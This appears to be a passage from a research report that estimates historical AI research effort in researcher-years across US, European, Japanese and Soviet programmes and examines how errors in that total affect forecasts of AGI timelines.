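The Community paid for half of these. If a researcher-year cost 100,000 ECU in the first two phases, the narrow total would be about 9,000 researcher-years.

### The same laboratory under two grants

*Double counting* means entering the same money or the same researcher twice. This was possible in Britain. Ringrose lists 17 British firms with Alvey or ESPRIT contracts, and 12 of them had both. GEC had 66 Alvey contracts and 45 from ESPRIT, and University College London had 17 and 6.

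A laboratory can hold both Alvey and ESPRIT contracts without its work being counted twice. Suppose it has ten researchers who spend 60% of their time on an Alvey grant and 40% on an ESPRIT project. If each programme lists everyone who took part, adding the lists gives 20 people. Dividing each budget by the full cost of a researcher-year gives the equivalent of six full-time researchers under Alvey and four under ESPRIT, which is correct. Estimates based on budgets therefore avoid counting people twice, as long as the same money is not counted twice.

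The same money can be counted twice in several ways. Member countries paid for ESPRIT through their contributions to the Community's general budget, so adding those contributions to ESPRIT's spending counts the Community's half twice. Universities could also ask the Community to pay up to 100% of a project's additional costs, while their existing budgets, mostly national public money, paid for permanent staff and buildings. Universities and research organisations held 36% of first-phase contracts, according to Ringrose. If those contracts were of average size and national governments covered half their cost, 18% of ESPRIT's total would also appear in national accounts. That is probably too high, because large firms tended to have larger projects. Adding ESPRIT to Alvey avoids most of this problem, since Alvey's budget did not include the general grants that paid for British professors.

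Adding ESPRIT to a survey of company research risks counting firms' contributions twice, as with Alvey. The Commission reported that ESPRIT supplied only about 2% of the largest companies' research spending, so those companies could have met their half of the costs with research they were already paying for.

A project could also move between programmes. Roger Hird, a British official who worked on both, told Ringrose that towards the end his office was putting Alvey proposals directly into ESPRIT. He gave the computer architecture project Flagship as an example. If both programmes' totals include the same work, the broad estimates count it twice, but the narrow ones exclude it.

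Deliberate duplication was probably rare in AI. David Talbot, who ran Alvey's software research before moving to the Commission, said Alvey and ESPRIT consulted in detail to avoid "funding a company twice to do the same work". Alvey's managers encouraged researchers to apply to ESPRIT where Alvey was weak, so British researchers were less active in ESPRIT's AI research, which Alvey already funded well, than in its computer architecture research.

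A careful count would list every contract, record what each funder paid to each partner, and include a partner's own contribution only after subtracting any other public grant. It would count staff by the fraction of their time spent on each project. The surviving records allow only part of this. Lists of participants show which organisations held both kinds of contract, but not how their staff divided their time. Subcontracted work is even harder to trace, because a contract signed in Britain counted as British even if a French laboratory did the work. Ringrose found that neither the Commission nor British departments could follow these payments closely. These gaps in tracking subcontracts make national shares unreliable but do not affect the Community total.

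### What ESPRIT leaves out in Germany and France

A count of ESPRIT alone misses far more research than it duplicates. From 1984 to 1988 German organisations received 680 million marks from ESPRIT, including commitments for later years, and 2,969 million from their own research ministry for information technology:

| Field | German ministry (million marks) | ESPRIT (million marks) |
|---|---|---|
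| Information processing | 903 | 320 |
| Electronic components | 995 | 200 |
| Manufacturing technology | 648 | 160 |
| Applications of microelectronics | 423 | none |

The German government's figures do not separate AI from the rest of information processing. If AI received 10% to 25% of the 903 million marks, the ministry paid for 360 to 900 researcher-years over five years, compared with about 1,400 from ESPRIT's first phase across the whole Community. The true number may be closer to the lower end, because the government described AI, parallel computing and "neuro-informatics" as new themes of its 1989 plan for information technology. Germany's national AI effort also included the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), founded in 1988, and Verbmobil, a speech translation project that began in 1993.

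France is harder to estimate. Its national research organisation, the CNRS, had a coordinated AI research programme in the 1980s, and the state computing institute INRIA also worked on AI. For France, the German report gives only what organisations received from ESPRIT, which was 408 million marks in the first phase, compared with Germany's 308 million. France's national spending on AI may have been as large as Germany's, but the estimates here leave it out.

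Other European programmes are missing too. The Community spent 19 million ECU on TELEMAN, which developed robots for the nuclear industry. EUREKA, a separate European scheme with about 1 billion ECU a year for all technologies, supported research on steering vehicles by image processing.

These omissions matter for growth rates as well as totals. The Community's spending on ESPRIT rose from 150 million ECU a year in the first phase to 320 million in the second, but some of this replaced national spending. As ESPRIT grew, the German government reduced or ended its own support for office systems, computer-aided design and several other subjects. It expected the Community's share of public funding for German information technology research to rise from about 20% to 50% by the late 1990s. A forecaster who used ESPRIT's budget to measure the growth of European AI research would count part of this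 shift from national to Community funding as new effort.

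## Soviet cybernetics, where budgets say little

No step of the formula for researcher-years works for Soviet cybernetics. There is no headline figure, so the fraction that officials spent is unknown. The subject was so broad that an AI share means little, and a sum in roubles is a poor guide to how many researchers it employed. Counting people gives a very rough estimate of 2,400 to 15,000 researcher-years of openly published AI research between 1964 and 1991. No range is justified for the Soviet total, because it would have to include secret military work of unknown size.

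### What counted as cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" in 1947 for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The Soviet press attacked the idea over the next few years, and in 1954 a Soviet dictionary of philosophy still called it a "reactionary pseudoscience". Opinion changed quickly after Stalin's death. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) dates the public rehabilitation of cybernetics to 1955–1959 and its open promotion to 1959–1964. By 1964 it had gone out of fashion in Western universities.

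In 1959 the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which coordinated most civilian research, set up a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, a radio engineer and navy admiral. Berg's 1962 plan for the Council would have covered "practically all of Soviet science". Even without that plan, a wide range of research developed under the label of cybernetics. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) lists machine translation, pattern recognition, economic planning, the study of signs and the psychology of thinking among the fields that did so.

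Scientists had good reasons to adopt the label. Under Stalin, officials had suppressed classical genetics and structural linguistics, and critics had denounced relativity and quantum mechanics as distortions of Marxist truth. Peters argues that the apparently neutral mathematics of cybernetics appealed to scientists tired of political oppression. Officials liked it too, because it seemed to offer control over society without Stalin's violence. Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* describes the Council as an institutional "umbrella" under which biologists could study genes as "units of hereditary information" and linguists could present the study of language as an exact science. Gerovitch writes that by the end of the 1960s, cybernetics had changed from a movement to reform Soviet science into a "shallow fashionable trend".

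Because existing laboratories took up the label, a budget for cybernetics in the early 1960s would have risen faster than the work itself.

A Soviet library index suggests that AI was a small part of Soviet cybernetics. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) lists 79 of the main headings that Soviet cataloguers used for that year's literature on cybernetics. Only three clearly describe AI: pattern recognition, the mathematical modelling of thought processes, and perceptrons, which are simple learning networks modelled on nerve cells. The others include queueing theory, mathematical genetics and electrical circuits. The three AI headings make up 4% of the list, or 8% if bionics, semiotics and "cybernetics and psychology" are included. Neither percentage is comparable to the AI shares given for the other programmes, because one heading may have covered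 a hundred times as much work as another.

The money was probably spread even less evenly than the headings. Soviet planners wanted a national network of computer centres to collect and process information, and the CIA thought this project had perhaps the highest priority in the long-range cybernetics programme. The agency's analysts noticed more than 100 new computer centres in 1965 alone. Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, was the main advocate of a similar network for managing the economy, which the government never built as planned. A complete budget for Soviet cybernetics, if one were found, might show that much of the money went to ordinary data processing.

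### Why roubles do not convert

Japan's Fifth Generation project also had a budget in a foreign currency, but its staff numbers can be used to calculate the cost per researcher in yen. No similar figures exist for Soviet AI, and the usual workarounds make the estimate worse.

Soviet planners set prices and wages, so a price in roubles did not show how scarce something was or what it cost to produce. The government also set the exchange rate, at 0.90 roubles to the dollar from 1961. At that rate, an institute that spent 1 million roubles in 1965 and employed 100 researchers (both invented numbers) had a budget of $1.1 million. That would have paid for only 40 researcher-years in an American university laboratory, so an estimate of the institute's staff based on its dollar budget would miss 60 of the 100 researchers.

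Even with a better exchange rate, Soviet budgets would be a poor measure of research effort, because institutes could not always buy what they had money for. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) judged that there were enough computers for small, high-priority military and civilian projects, while other users faced shortages and delays. Two institutes with the same budget could therefore have very different equipment, depending on their priority in the plan.

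Some of the research was secret military work. The CIA's 1966 study mentions reports of classified research on automatic pattern recognition under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences. A Soviet scientist said this research was "not in the plan", so even someone with the full civilian plan for cybernetics would not have found it. Secrecy also wasted effort that a count of researcher-years would still include. According to the 1985 report, Soviet computer specialists duplicated a good deal of work because they didn't know what others were doing.

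Official staff statistics are no more reliable. Soviet statisticians counted "scientific workers", a category that included university teachers and holders of higher degrees even if they did little research, whereas the Frascati definition of a researcher covers only people engaged in research. Dividing Soviet science spending by the number of scientific workers therefore understates the cost per researcher, and using that cost to estimate staff numbers from an AI budget gives too many researchers.

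### Six new institutes in one year

The CIA reported in 1966 that six new institutes had roughly doubled the number of Soviet cybernetics institutes in a single year, but its descriptions of them give a different impression from the count.

| City | What was new in 1965 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Tashkent | The first cybernetics institute in Central Asia | Planning and managing chemical plants and other enterprises, with some biology |
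| Yerevan | A reorganised computer centre | Economics, linguistics, machine translation, archaeology and sociology |
| Minsk | An institute of "technical cybernetics" | The CIA gives only the name |
| Baku | A reorganised computer centre | Mathematical theory, and management of the local oil and chemical industry |
| Gorky | A research institute at the state university | Control systems |
| Leningrad | An institute for social research | Economic control, the physiology of work and programmed teaching |

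Research did not double in 1965 when the number of institutes did. The institutes in Yerevan and Baku replaced computer centres that presumably already had staff, and machine translation in Yerevan is the only work in the table that is clearly AI under the narrow definition used for the other programmes. A forecaster who measured AI effort by the number of institutes would record a 100% increase that year, when the real increase may have been close to zero.

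The institutes' sizes are also uncertain. According to the CIA, Baku had 14 laboratories and Leningrad had nine, but a laboratory could be almost any size. The largest number in the report is the 6,000 people planners intended to house at a new cybernetics centre in Kiev. The centre was also supposed to train students and run an experimental factory, and some of the housing was presumably for families, so the figure is not a reliable count of research staff. It also comes from a plan, so it doesn't show how many people moved in.

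Journal counts, like institute counts, include work outside AI. Four new cybernetics journals started in 1965, but one dealt with automatic measurement and another with economics. Conference papers are slightly more useful because their subjects are narrower. The first national symposium on automatic pattern recognition, in June 1965, included more than 60 papers, on subjects including reading data into computers, medical diagnosis and the recognition of oil-bearing rock. A general cybernetics meeting in Tbilisi that November included about 130 papers, with heuristics and AI as one of four topics. If each topic had the same number of papers, the two meetings included about 90 papers on AI. That suggests a field of roughly a hundred active researchers, unless many of the papers had several authors or the same people spoke at both meetings.

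### The names on the CIA's list

An earlier CIA report, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964), allows a more direct count. It treats AI as a part of cybernetics and relies chiefly on openly published Soviet literature. It gives no budget figures or staff totals, but an appendix names 94 people in the Soviet Union, most of them at about 30 institutes, and notes what each worked on.

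About 30 of the 94 people don't belong in a count of AI researchers. They include philosophers, psychologists, people who studied the human eye, editors of technical collections and writers for the general public. Three of them wrote "Can a Machine Think?", an article published by an aviation institute in Kazan. Without these 30, roughly 65 people remain, most of whom worked on pattern recognition, reading machines or programs that learned. Eight people appear under more than one institute but are counted only once here.

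Some of this research was plainly AI by any definition based on the task. Mark Aizerman in Moscow taught a computer to recognise handwritten digits without telling it which features to look for. The program treated each image as a point in a many-dimensional space. To classify a new image, it gave each training example a score that was highest at that example's point and fell with distance from it. It then added the scores for each digit and chose the digit with the highest total. With ten training examples of each digit, it recognised all the test images when Aizerman used five digits and 85% when he used all ten.

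The CIA's judgement of the whole field was less reliable than its list of names. The agency concluded that Soviet AI research was about as advanced as American research, and would continue to progress at least as fast because the government and the Communist Party strongly supported it. Some of the evidence for this support was indirect, since analysts took the unusual freedom with which Soviet scientists discussed thinking machines as a sign that officials considered the subject important. For some research on learning and self-organising systems, they had seen only the titles of papers.

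The report also predicted that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment once the theory was ready. This was too optimistic. By 1985 the agency found that the United States led by three to more than ten years in every kind of general-purpose computer technology, and it expected the gap to widen. This later assessment covered hardware rather than AI, but AI researchers needed the hardware.

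Intelligence analysts have some reason to exaggerate a rival's progress, because missing a dangerous programme is usually a worse mistake for them than overrating a weak one. The 1966 report said that some Soviet officials and thinkers believed cybernetics could decide the contest between East and West. Yet American visitors to a 1965 control conference in Odessa thought most Soviet work on computer control was still at the planning stage or in limited use.

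The list of names is harder to exaggerate, since these people existed and most had published research. It probably undercounts the people involved, because it leaves out assistants, programmers and anyone whose work was secret.

### The Academy's own AI programme

In 1973 the Academy of Sciences set up a scientific council on AI. An AI section within the Council on Cybernetics followed a year later. Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general, headed both, and Kirtchik notes that they overlapped considerably.

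In 1986, while asking the Academy for a new and stronger AI council, Pospelov told its members that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". Most Soviet researchers in the field saw computers as tools for assisting human thought and rejected the idea that a machine might think for itself. They were more interested in controlling systems too complicated to describe exactly.

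The best-known example was "situational management", which Dmitry Pospelov (no relation to the general, as far as Kirtchik indicates) developed from the mid-1960s. It was meant for systems such as a seaport or a city, where people act unpredictably and no single quantity sums up what the managers want. The program worked from a description of the situation rather than from equations, and had to reason much as a person would with approximate terms such as "quite far" and "very close". This counts as AI under the narrow definition because the aim was to make a machine reason and plan, though it might have been classed as management science in an American budget.

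The Academy's label also left out research that Western readers would call AI. Aizerman's learning group, which the CIA had counted in 1964, took no part in the Academy's AI bodies. Neither did Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who later became famous for their mathematical theory of learning from examples. The Academy placed such work under "adaptive systems" and "bionics".

Chess shows how much the definition of AI mattered. Kaissa, written by a Moscow group under Mikhail Donskoy, became world champion among chess programs. Members of the AI programme classed it as operations research because it searched through combinations of moves and did not imitate a human player. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion and an electrical engineer, tried instead to make a program think like a chess master. His approach fitted the Soviet idea of AI much better, but he never got the program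 to play competitively. Both projects count as AI if it is defined by the task, as in the estimate for ARPA's speech research.

Kirtchik reports that the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 specialists capable of leading an AI project in 1975. Kirtchik also cites Germogen Pospelov's 1986 estimate that 250 people were working on AI in the country, when the United States probably had several thousand in universities and private research centres.

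Pospelov had a reason to choose a low number, since he was trying to persuade the Academy that Soviet AI had fallen behind and needed help. But the comparison with America is believable. The estimates for 1984 to 1988 imply that the US government paid for about 1,400 researcher-years of AI annually, and companies paid for more. The figure of 250 must also exclude most of the people the Academy classed under other names.

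### An estimate from people

The simplest substitute for a budget is a straight line between the two counts, from 65 people in 1964 to 250 in 1986. This gives about 160 people in 1975, or teams of about five for that year's 30 to 35 project leaders, which seems reasonable. The middle estimate follows this line to 1986, then stays at 250 until the Soviet Union ended in 1991.

The low estimate assumes that each person counted spent only half their time on AI. Many probably did. Glushkov, for example, also ran an institute, edited journals and promoted a national computer network. The high estimate assumes three full-time researchers for each person counted, to allow for unlisted assistants and the groups that the Academy did not call AI.

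| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers, 1964 | 33 | 65 | 195 |
| Full-time researchers, 1986 | 125 | 250 | 750 |
| Researcher-years, 1964–1986 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 11,000 |
| Researcher-years, 1964–1991 | 2,400 | 4,900 | 15,000 |

The factors of one half and three are guesses, and the high estimate is about six times the low one. A factor of three may be too low for 1986, because the Academy's definition had become so narrow. The estimate also leaves out research before 1964, which was probably small by comparison.

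These estimates exclude secret research, except by accident where the same person also published. Soviet military AI could have been a few small groups or larger than everything in the table, and neither the CIA's lists nor the Academy's figures help determine which. The table therefore should not serve as an estimate of the whole Soviet effort, even with wider limits.

The growth rate is doubtful too. An increase from 65 people to 250 in 22 years is about 6% a year, but the two counts cover different subjects. Most of the people in the first count worked on recognition and learning, which the Academy's AI programme largely excluded by 1986. Under a constant definition, Soviet AI research probably grew faster, but nobody can say how much faster without knowing how many people worked on "adaptive systems" and "bionics".

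## A combined estimate and its error

Between 1964 and 2000, the programmes with usable budgets paid for about 34,500 researcher-years of AI under the narrow definition and about 56,000 under the broad one. Allowing for errors in the budgets, the costs and the definition of AI, a fair range is 20,000 to 60,000. Open Soviet research adds perhaps 5,000, and secret Soviet research adds an unknown number. A forecaster can still use a range this wide, because people have probably done five to fifteen times as much AI research since 2000 as in the four decades before.

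### The programmes in one table

In the table, the low end of each range combines the smallest AI share with the highest cost per researcher-year, and the high end does the reverse. The best estimate uses the narrow definition of AI.

| Programme | Money spent | AI share | Cost per researcher-year | Researcher-years, range | Best estimate | Staff count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPTO, 1964–1975 | $303 million | 20%–50% | $39,000–$55,000 | 1,100–3,900 | 1,550 | None |
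| IPTO, 1976–1983 | Interpolated | | | 1,300–4,000 | 1,900 | None |
| Strategic Computing, 1984–1993 | $1,000 million | 13%–40% | $105,000–$140,000 | 900–3,800 | 2,200 | None |
| Other US government AI, 1984–1988 | $611 million | 67%–100% | $98,000–$133,000 | 3,100–6,200 | 5,500 | None |
| All US government AI, 1989–2000 | $1,400–2,200 million | 100% | $130,000–$163,000 | 8,600–16,900 | 12,500 | None |
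| Pattern Information Processing (Japan), 1971–1980 | ¥22 billion | 50%–100% | ¥9 million | 1,200–2,400 | 1,200 | None |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion | 20%–100% | ¥12–21 million | 500–4,400 | 1,050 | 590 people in 1991 |
| Alvey, from 1983 | £333 million | 20%–35% | £35,000–£65,000 | 1,000–3,300 | 1,500 | Almost 2,000 participants |
| ESPRIT, 1984–1998 | 11 billion ECU | 10%–19% | 114,000–173,000 ECU | 6,300–18,300 | 7,900 | 3,000 researchers late in the first phase |
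| Soviet Union, open research, 1964–1991 | No usable figure | | | 2,400–15,000 | 4,900 | 65 people in 1964, 250 in 1986 |

The totals for the whole American government already cover only AI. The 67% share allows for the possibility that Goldstein defined AI too broadly for 1984 to 1988.

Excluding the Soviet Union, the best estimates add up to 35,300 researcher-years. That sum counts about 800 of them twice, because the row for 1989 to 2000 also includes Strategic Computing's work after 1988, so the corrected total is 34,500. The United States accounts for two-thirds of this total. More than a third of the total comes from American funding after 1988, the years with the worst records.

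The staff counts for ESPRIT, Alvey and the Fifth Generation project roughly confirm the assumed costs. But they include everyone on a programme, chip designers as well as AI researchers, so they can't be used to check the assumed AI share, which is less reliable than the costs.

### The United States from 1984 to 1988

Federal AI funding for these five years came to $1,045.7 million with Strategic Computing and $610.7 million without it. At roughly $100,000 to $200,000 per researcher-year, that could have paid for between about 3,100 researcher-years (the smaller sum at the higher cost) and 10,500 (the larger sum at the lower cost).

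Using measured costs instead raises the bottom of this range to about 4,500 researcher-years, which is the smaller sum divided by the industrial cost. The top, the larger sum divided by the university cost, stays at 10,500 because that cost averaged almost exactly $100,000 in these years.

A better estimate divides basic research funding by the university cost per researcher-year and applied research funding by the industrial cost, as before. For Strategic Computing, the table includes only the AI work, using the middle estimate and a cost of $125,000 per researcher-year. The National Research Council reports that about 60% of the programme's funds went to industry. At 1988 costs, that split gives an average of $126,000, which supports the assumed figure.

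| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research ($ million) | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 | 360.2 |
| University cost ($) | 90,000 | 95,000 | 98,500 | 102,000 | 105,500 | |
| Researcher-years | 490 | 660 | 830 | 840 | 820 | 3,640 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing ($ million) | 12.5 | 31 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 73 | 250.5 |
| Industrial cost ($) | 124,000 | 130,000 | 133,000 | 137,000 | 140,000 | |
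| Researcher-years | 100 | 240 | 410 | 580 | 520 | 1,850 |
| AI within Strategic Computing ($ million) | 19.6 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 44.9 | 45 | 178.6 |
| Researcher-years | 160 | 220 | 330 | 360 | 360 | 1,430 |
| **All researcher-years** | 750 | 1,120 | 1,570 | 1,780 | 1,700 | 6,920 |

The total is about 6,900 researcher-years. Annual effort grew more slowly than funding, at about 23% a year compared with 27%, because each researcher-year became more expensive.

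Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. Counting all of Strategic Computing as AI raises the total to about 9,000, and leaving the programme out lowers it to 5,500. Reducing the rest of Goldstein's figures by a third, in case the categories were too broad, gives 5,100. Using the industrial cost per researcher for all research outside Strategic Computing gives 6,000, the smallest change of the four, so the estimate for these years depends more on which work is counted as AI than on the assumed cost of a researcher.

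### How errors combine

The formula for researcher-years uses multiplication and division, so its errors are easiest to express as factors. An uncertainty of a factor of 1.5 means there is about a two in three chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5.

Take an invented programme. Its spending is uncertain by 1.5 times, its AI share by 2 times, its cost per researcher-year by 1.5 times, and an allowance for overlaps and gaps by 1.3 times. If all four errors push the result in the same direction, it is wrong by 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.3, or almost 6 times. If the errors are independent, some of them will probably cancel. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and independent errors in a sum combine *in quadrature*, as the square root of the sum of their squares:

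ln F = √[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.3)²] = √(0.16 + 0.48 + 0.16 + 0.07) ≈ 0.94

The combined uncertainty F is therefore about a factor of 2.6. More than half of the sum under the root comes from the AI share. Knowing the cost of a researcher-year exactly would reduce F only to 2.3, while narrowing the uncertainty of the AI share from a factor of 2 to 1.4 would reduce it to 2.0. A historian with limited time would therefore do better to classify projects than to look up salaries.

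Errors cancel further when programmes are added together. If every best estimate in the combined table, excluding the Soviet Union, were independently wrong by 50%, the total would be wrong by only about 23%. The error would be smaller still if the programmes were similar in size, but ESPRIT and the American years after 1988 make up well over half of the total.

Errors that all the programmes share do not cancel in the combined estimate. The narrow definition excludes computer architecture in every country, so counting the building of machines for AI as AI research would raise almost every row. The broad total is 1.6 times the narrow one. Much of the error in costs is also shared, because the American and British figures are both based on one survey of American companies.

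| Source of error | Uncertainty in the total | Shared between programmes? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | 1.6 times | Yes |
| Cost of a researcher-year | 1.25 times | Mostly |
| Each programme's own figures | 1.25 times | No |
| All three, in quadrature | 1.8 times | |

The first factor comes from comparing the two definitions, the second is a judgement, and the third comes from the 50% errors in the example above. Dividing and multiplying 34,500 by 1.8 gives a range of roughly 20,000 to 60,000.

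More data would not settle a disagreement about definitions, so it is not a statistical error. A forecaster who has chosen the narrow definition, and accepts how these estimates apply it, can leave out the first row. The uncertainty then falls to a factor of about 1.4, or a range of 25,000 to 47,000.

### Members, conferences and doctorates

The total helps a forecaster only if its relation to all AI research is known, as the argument's fifth premise assumed. Other records allow a rough test of that premise. In 1988 the programmes supported about 2,700 full-time AI researchers, including those paid by European firms under matched funding. About 1,700 were American, 600 worked under ESPRIT, 300 under Alvey and 100 on the Fifth Generation project.

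| Evidence | Figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Society membership | About 13,000 members of AAAI, 1990 | Five times the 2,700 researchers |
| Published total of researchers | "Several thousand" in the United States, 1986 | Two to three times the 1,600 the US government paid for that year |
| Doctorates | 100 from Strategic Computing by 1988 | At most a sixth of its AI researcher-years |
| Conference attendance | About 101,000 at 16 AI conferences, 2025 | A guide to recent effort only |

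AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, was the largest AI society, but many of its members can't have been researchers. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, describes how the craze for expert systems in the early 1980s increased attendance at the society's conferences and made their trade shows a good source of income. Attendance figures from those years would therefore include people who had come to buy or sell software. But researchers outside the United States often belonged to other societies.

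The "several thousand" Americans come from Kirtchik's history of Soviet AI, and the comparison assumes that the phrase means 3,000 to 5,000.

The doctorates provide a check on only one programme, Strategic Computing. They account for at most 250 of the 1,400 researcher-years it devoted to AI by 1988, and probably fewer, since many of the doctorates were presumably in other parts of computer science.

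None of this evidence contradicts the budgets. It would reveal an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten, but not one that was wrong by a factor of two.

### Was the government's share steady?

If "several thousand" means 3,000 to 5,000, the US government paid for between a third and a half of American AI research in 1986. Its share was almost certainly higher around 1970, when IBM had lost interest in AI and the boom in expert systems had not begun.

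Patent counts suggest that the share kept falling after 1986. The National Research Council found that the number of AI-related patents issued in the United States each year rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, or by about 22% a year. Private firms held the vast majority of them. The Pentagon's planned spending on machine intelligence was flat for most of the 1990s. Part of the rise in patents came from new rules that made algorithms easier to patent, so private research probably grew more slowly than the patent count.

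Sales figures suggest a smaller private effort. In about 1997 the North American market for expert systems was worth roughly $250 million a year, about 70% of all commercial AI, which puts the whole market near $360 million. If AI companies spent a fifth of their sales on research, they spent about $70 million a year, compared with the $120 million to $180 million estimated for the US government. But this estimate leaves out most of the work of leading patent holders such as IBM and Hitachi, which could build AI into their own products without selling it as AI.

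AI research as a whole may also have been less volatile than government budgets. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied AI papers and patents over several decades and found that the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when funding fell, did not stand out from the long-run trend. If so, other sponsors may have made up for some of the government's cuts. The evidence is weak because their series has only one data point per decade before 2000, and a six-year slump could easily fall between two of them.

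Today the answer depends heavily on what one counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to industry alone. But universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12% and industry 11%, and much of the university work presumably had public funding. Corporate investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), though this is not a measure of research spending.

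The government's share therefore fell, so a forecast that takes its growth rate from government budgets will be too low. If the share fell from 75% in 1970 to 35% in 1995 (plausible figures, but guesses), total AI research grew about three percentage points a year faster than government-funded research.

The 34,500 researcher-years include about 4,500 that European firms and universities were supposed to pay for under Alvey and ESPRIT. Dividing by the government share to get a world total would count these twice, so they are subtracted first, leaving about 30,000 that governments paid for. If that was half of all AI research, the world total for 1960 to 2000 was about 60,000 researcher-years. The government share is uncertain by a factor of 1.5. Combining this in quadrature with the earlier factor of 1.8 gives a factor of 2, or a range of 30,000 to 120,000. The estimate of 60,000 may be somewhat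 low because the budgets omit French and German national programmes and all Soviet funding.

### What the error does to a forecast

A simple forecasting rule shows how much a wrong total could matter. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend that after a period T without success, one put the chance of success in a further period N at N/(T + N).

Sevilla and Erdil's rule corrects a fault in Laplace's, whose answer depends on how time is divided into trials. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years and the decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 2/3 that the next decade will also be quiet. If the decade counts as ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 50%, which is what N/(T + N) gives when N equals T. Sevilla and Erdil wrote about time, but the correction also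 suits research effort, because a researcher-year is no more natural a trial than a researcher-month. They warn that the rule gives too high a chance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record of failure is still short.

If the field has already used 10,000 researcher-years and has another 10,000 to come, the chance of success is 50%. If it has already used 20,000, with the same 10,000 still to come, the chance is 33%. A forecaster in 2000 would have had good reason to worry about a factor-of-two error in these budgets.

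A forecaster today also has to count the effort since 2000. If the earlier total is one unit and the effort since then was ten times as large, the combined total is 11 units. Doubling the earlier total raises this to 12 units, an increase of only 9%, and lowers the chance of success in the next 11 units of work from 50% to 48%.

Recent headcounts suggest that ten times is about right. Stanford HAI counts about 520,000 leading AI authors and inventors in 21 countries in 2025, not including China. The United States has 220,520, India 50,460 and Germany 48,520. If these people spent an average of a fifth of their time on AI research, they did about 105,000 researcher-years in 2025, more than the middle estimate for the whole world from 1960 to 2000. If research effort grew by 11% a year, the rate Davidson used, the total since 2000 is about a million researcher-years, or 16 times the earlier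 total. The one-fifth is a guess, and at one-tenth the ratio would be eight.

Conference attendance gives a similar figure. If the average participant went to two of the 16 conferences, about 50,000 different people attended in 2025. Counting them as full-time researchers and working backwards in the same way gives eight times the earlier total. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a much larger figure of about 519,000 AI development workers in the United States in March 2026. This is better treated as an upper limit on the number of American researchers, because it includes people who deploy AI systems as well as those who design them.

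Publication counts don't require an estimate of how people divide their time. Stanford HAI's count of AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Combined with Muehlhauser and Sinick's earlier series, it implies about nine times as many papers from 2001 to 2025 as in the previous forty years. The two databases define AI differently, and the amount of work that goes into an average paper may have changed.

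Douglas and Verstyuk found the slowest growth, with AI papers and patents doubling only every ten years. That implies about five times as much output since 2000 as before. The number of researchers could have grown even more slowly. In their model, output is Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8, where K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. Computing power doubled about every two years, so K^0.2 doubled every ten, which would explain the growth in output without any more researchers. But they measure L by the number of people in computing occupations, not the number of AI researchers, and growth that slow is hard to reconcile with half a million AI authors and inventors in 2025.

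The table shows the results of applying the rule to each case. The last column gives the chance of success if the total work done so far were doubled. Without the correction, that chance would be 50%.

| Basis | Effort since 2000, as a multiple of the earlier total | Increase in the whole if the earlier total doubles | Chance falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast made in 2000 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
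| Papers and patents doubling every ten years | 5 | 17% | 46% |
| Joined publication counts | 9 | 10% | 48% |
| Growth of 11% a year throughout | 13 | 7% | 48% |
| Authors and inventors at one-fifth time | 16 | 6% | 49% |

Even in the slowest case, a factor-of-two error in everything before 2000 changes the chance by only four percentage points.

Davidson's method counts percentage increases, so it is also insensitive to the size of the earlier total. If people did twice as much AI research in every year before 2000 as the estimates suggest, the number of failed trials up to 2000 stays the same. The total's growth since then falls from 11-fold to 6-fold, which reduces the number of trials since 2000 from about 240 to 180, out of roughly 700 since 1956. Davidson also tried starting the count in 2000, because he judged that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable at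 about that time. Ignoring all the earlier failures raised the central forecast for 2036 from 8% to 10%. The high estimate, for someone who initially thought AGI fairly easy, rose from 15% to 25%.

Growth rates matter more. With the same starting assumptions, Davidson's forecast for 2036 rises from 3% if the number of AI researchers grows by 3% a year to 6% at 7% growth, 8% at 11% and 11% at 21%. The budgets give some support for the 11% growth rate, which Davidson extrapolated back from recent papers. Under the narrow definition, DARPA-funded AI research rose from about 110 researcher-years in fiscal 1967 to about 960 in 1988, or 11% a year.

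The agreement depends partly on the choice of end year, because 1988 was close to a peak. In 1989 DARPA's computing office had less than $31 million for AI, enough for about 280 researcher-years. A series ending in 1989 would show growth of only about 4% a year, and Davidson's forecast would fall by almost half. This comparison exaggerates the drop, since the 1988 figure covers the whole agency and the 1989 figure only one office. Even so, a change in what a budget line covers can affect such a forecast more than a factor-of-two error in the total would.
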